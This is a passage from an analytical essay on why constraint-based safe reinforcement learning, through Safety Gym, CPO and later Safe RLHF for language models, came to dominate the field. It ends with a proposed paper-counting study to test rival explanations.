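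This explains why Safety Gym has a cost signal, and why the signal would probably have turned up in some other suite if OpenAI had never written one. It doesn't explain why constraints became so dominant afterwards. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described six approaches to safe exploration:

- judging an agent by its worst outcomes;
- learning from demonstrations;
- exploring in simulation;
- staying within a region known to be safe;
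- letting a trusted policy rule out risky actions;
- asking a person.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentioned constraints on a separate safety function only as one variant of bounded exploration, its fourth approach to safe exploration. The idea was decades old but not yet central to the field. Safety Gym may have made it central, or CPO may have done so by showing that constraints worked with neural networks. Achiam and colleagues used CPO to train networks with thousands of parameters under constraints, a result that was not yet available when Amodei and colleagues wrote "Concrete Problems".

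### Funding and ease of publication

Another possibility is that researchers worked on navigation because they could get it funded and published. The funding for two of the papers fits this explanation. The engineering company Siemens and Berkeley Deep Drive, a university centre for research on self-driving cars, supported Achiam and colleagues' work on CPO. ExxonMobil helped fund SafeOR-Gym, whose problems include fuel blending and plant scheduling, and one of the paper's authors works at ExxonMobil. But a funder may choose a project because it already likes the topic, so these two examples can't show that funding led researchers to the topic.

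How easily work can be published probably matters at least as much. A paper on cost limits can report a reward, a cost and a comparison with eight older methods, while one on side effects has to persuade reviewers that its method would work for damage nobody thought to measure. Wainwright and Eckersley call it cheating to penalise an agent specifically for disturbing green cells, even though that would be the quickest way to score well. The assistant professors in Fujimura's study, who had no simulator, avoided fundamental problems for similar reasons.

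This explanation accounts well for the popularity of robots that steer around obstacles, which Lucchi and colleagues chose without Safety Gym. It explains the details less well. A company that wants working robots should care about gusts of wind, faulty sensors and wrong estimates of a robot's weight. Safe-control-gym includes all of these and Safety Gym doesn't, yet Safety Gym became the standard. A funder would also have no reason to insist on gremlins or a limit of 25.

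Ease of publication is also hard to separate from the influence of tools, because the suites and libraries help make papers on cost limits easy to write.

### The move to language models

Much safety research, including work on constrained RL, moved to language models, which need neither MuJoCo nor Safety Gym. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University trained a language model to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. Five of the eight authors had also worked on Safety-Gymnasium.

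People first labelled each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed answer to someone planning a crime might win the first comparison and lose the second. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the first set of choices and a cost model on the second, together with the safety labels. Harmful answers should get a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. The language model then had to solve this problem:

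maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

Here x is the user's prompt, y is the answer, R is helpfulness, C is the cost and d sets how strict the limit is.

Dai and colleagues first required every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They replaced this with a limit on the average cost because RL methods could not easily enforce the stricter requirement. Under the new rule, a model passes if its average cost plus a constant, d, is zero or less. Suppose nine answers each have a cost of −2 and a tenth has a cost of 10. The average is −0.8, so the model passes if d is 0 and fails if d is 1. Harmless answers can therefore cancel out a harmful one, whereas in Safety Gym a safe step adds nothing to the total.

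"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes training Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds, using a Lagrangian method to enforce a limit on average cost. Earlier work had applied this kind of limit to entering danger zones on a floor, and here it applied to conversations. Human evaluators judged the model both more helpful and less harmful after the training.

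It is uncertain how much of this came from Safety Gym. Dai and colleagues credit their constrained objective to a 2017 paper and the Lagrangian method to a textbook from the 1990s. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes their algorithm as PPO-Lagrangian and cites Ray and colleagues for it. Dai's team had worked with Safety-Gymnasium, which may well have made constraints a natural choice. In that case, the suite influenced a field where nobody could run it. But anyone who knew the older mathematics could have had the same idea.

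Later work soon changed the limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one follow-up, HC-RLHF, requires high confidence that the model is safe, and another, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. A third, SafeDPO, keeps the constrained problem but replaces RL with supervised learning. The paper's own method balances reward against cost as the model generates text, without changing its weights. Most of the robot suites still score methods on average cost. That fits the idea that an established suite slows such changes, although some researchers who use robots have also tried stricter limits.

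The move to language models helps explain why nobody needed a simulator like Safety Gym for scalable oversight, and why few people built better gridworlds. It came too late to explain the first years after Safety Gym's release. Safe RLHF appeared in October 2023, after the cost limit, the robots and the usual baselines were already in place. The move also does little to explain why the researchers who stayed with simulated robots kept working on the same tasks.

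### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test these explanations against one another by counting papers. They would include every paper on RL safety published in a fixed set of conferences and journals from 2014 to 2022, and count later papers separately because chatbots then changed the field. For each paper, they would record the problem it addressed, its definition of safety, the environments and engine it used, who funded it, and what its authors had worked on before.

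The basic comparison resembles the one in the study of patented mice:

log N_pt = α_p + β_t + Ψ · Suite_pt

N_pt is the expected number of papers on problem p in year t. α_p accounts for some problems being more popular than others, and β_t accounts for growth in the whole field. Suite_pt is 1 once the problem has had a major new suite for at least a year, and 0 otherwise. Suppose papers on safe exploration rose from 40 in the three years before Safety Gym to 120 in the three years after, while papers on reward hacking rose from 20 to 40. Safe exploration papers would have tripled while reward hacking papers doubled, so the suite's estimated effect would be a factor of 1.5, and Ψ would be about 0.41.

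SafeLife makes the comparison more useful because it gave side effects a benchmark suite at almost the same time as safe exploration got one. If any decent suite is enough to attract research, work on both problems should have grown faster than work on reward hacking. If only work on safe exploration did, the likelier causes are OpenAI's reputation, the ready-made methods or the nature of the problem.

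The explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Around November 2019 | Around October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym steered the field | Authors who had defined safety in other ways switch to cost limits | No change in topics |
| MuJoCo's fee kept problems out | No change in topics | New laboratories arrive and bring new topics |
| Constraints were already winning | Their share grows as fast before the release as after it, including in papers that don't use the suite | No change in topics |
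| Funding and publication favoured navigation | Navigation is just as common on free engines, and topics change when grants do | No change in topics |
| Researchers left for language models | Little change until later | Little change until authors begin to leave, and then their old problems reappear in papers on text |

The second column depends most on following individual researchers. A researcher who wrote about reversible actions in 2018 and cost limits in 2021 is better evidence of steering than a new doctoral student who started with Safety Gym. But that researcher might have switched because they had read about CPO, so the study should also check whether people who never used the suite switched at the same rate.

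The study would have weaknesses. People tend to build suites for problems that are already becoming popular, so a rise in papers after a suite's release would be weak evidence of its influence unless the earlier trend was flatter. Papers take a year or more to appear, which would make the effects of events in 2019 hard to separate from those of events in 2021. Five problems are very few for a statistical comparison, and the results could depend on how readers classify the papers. Two people who don't know the publication dates should classify each paper, and they would need to agree beforehand whether a robot that learns to avoid Safety Gym's vases counts as safe exploration or side effects.
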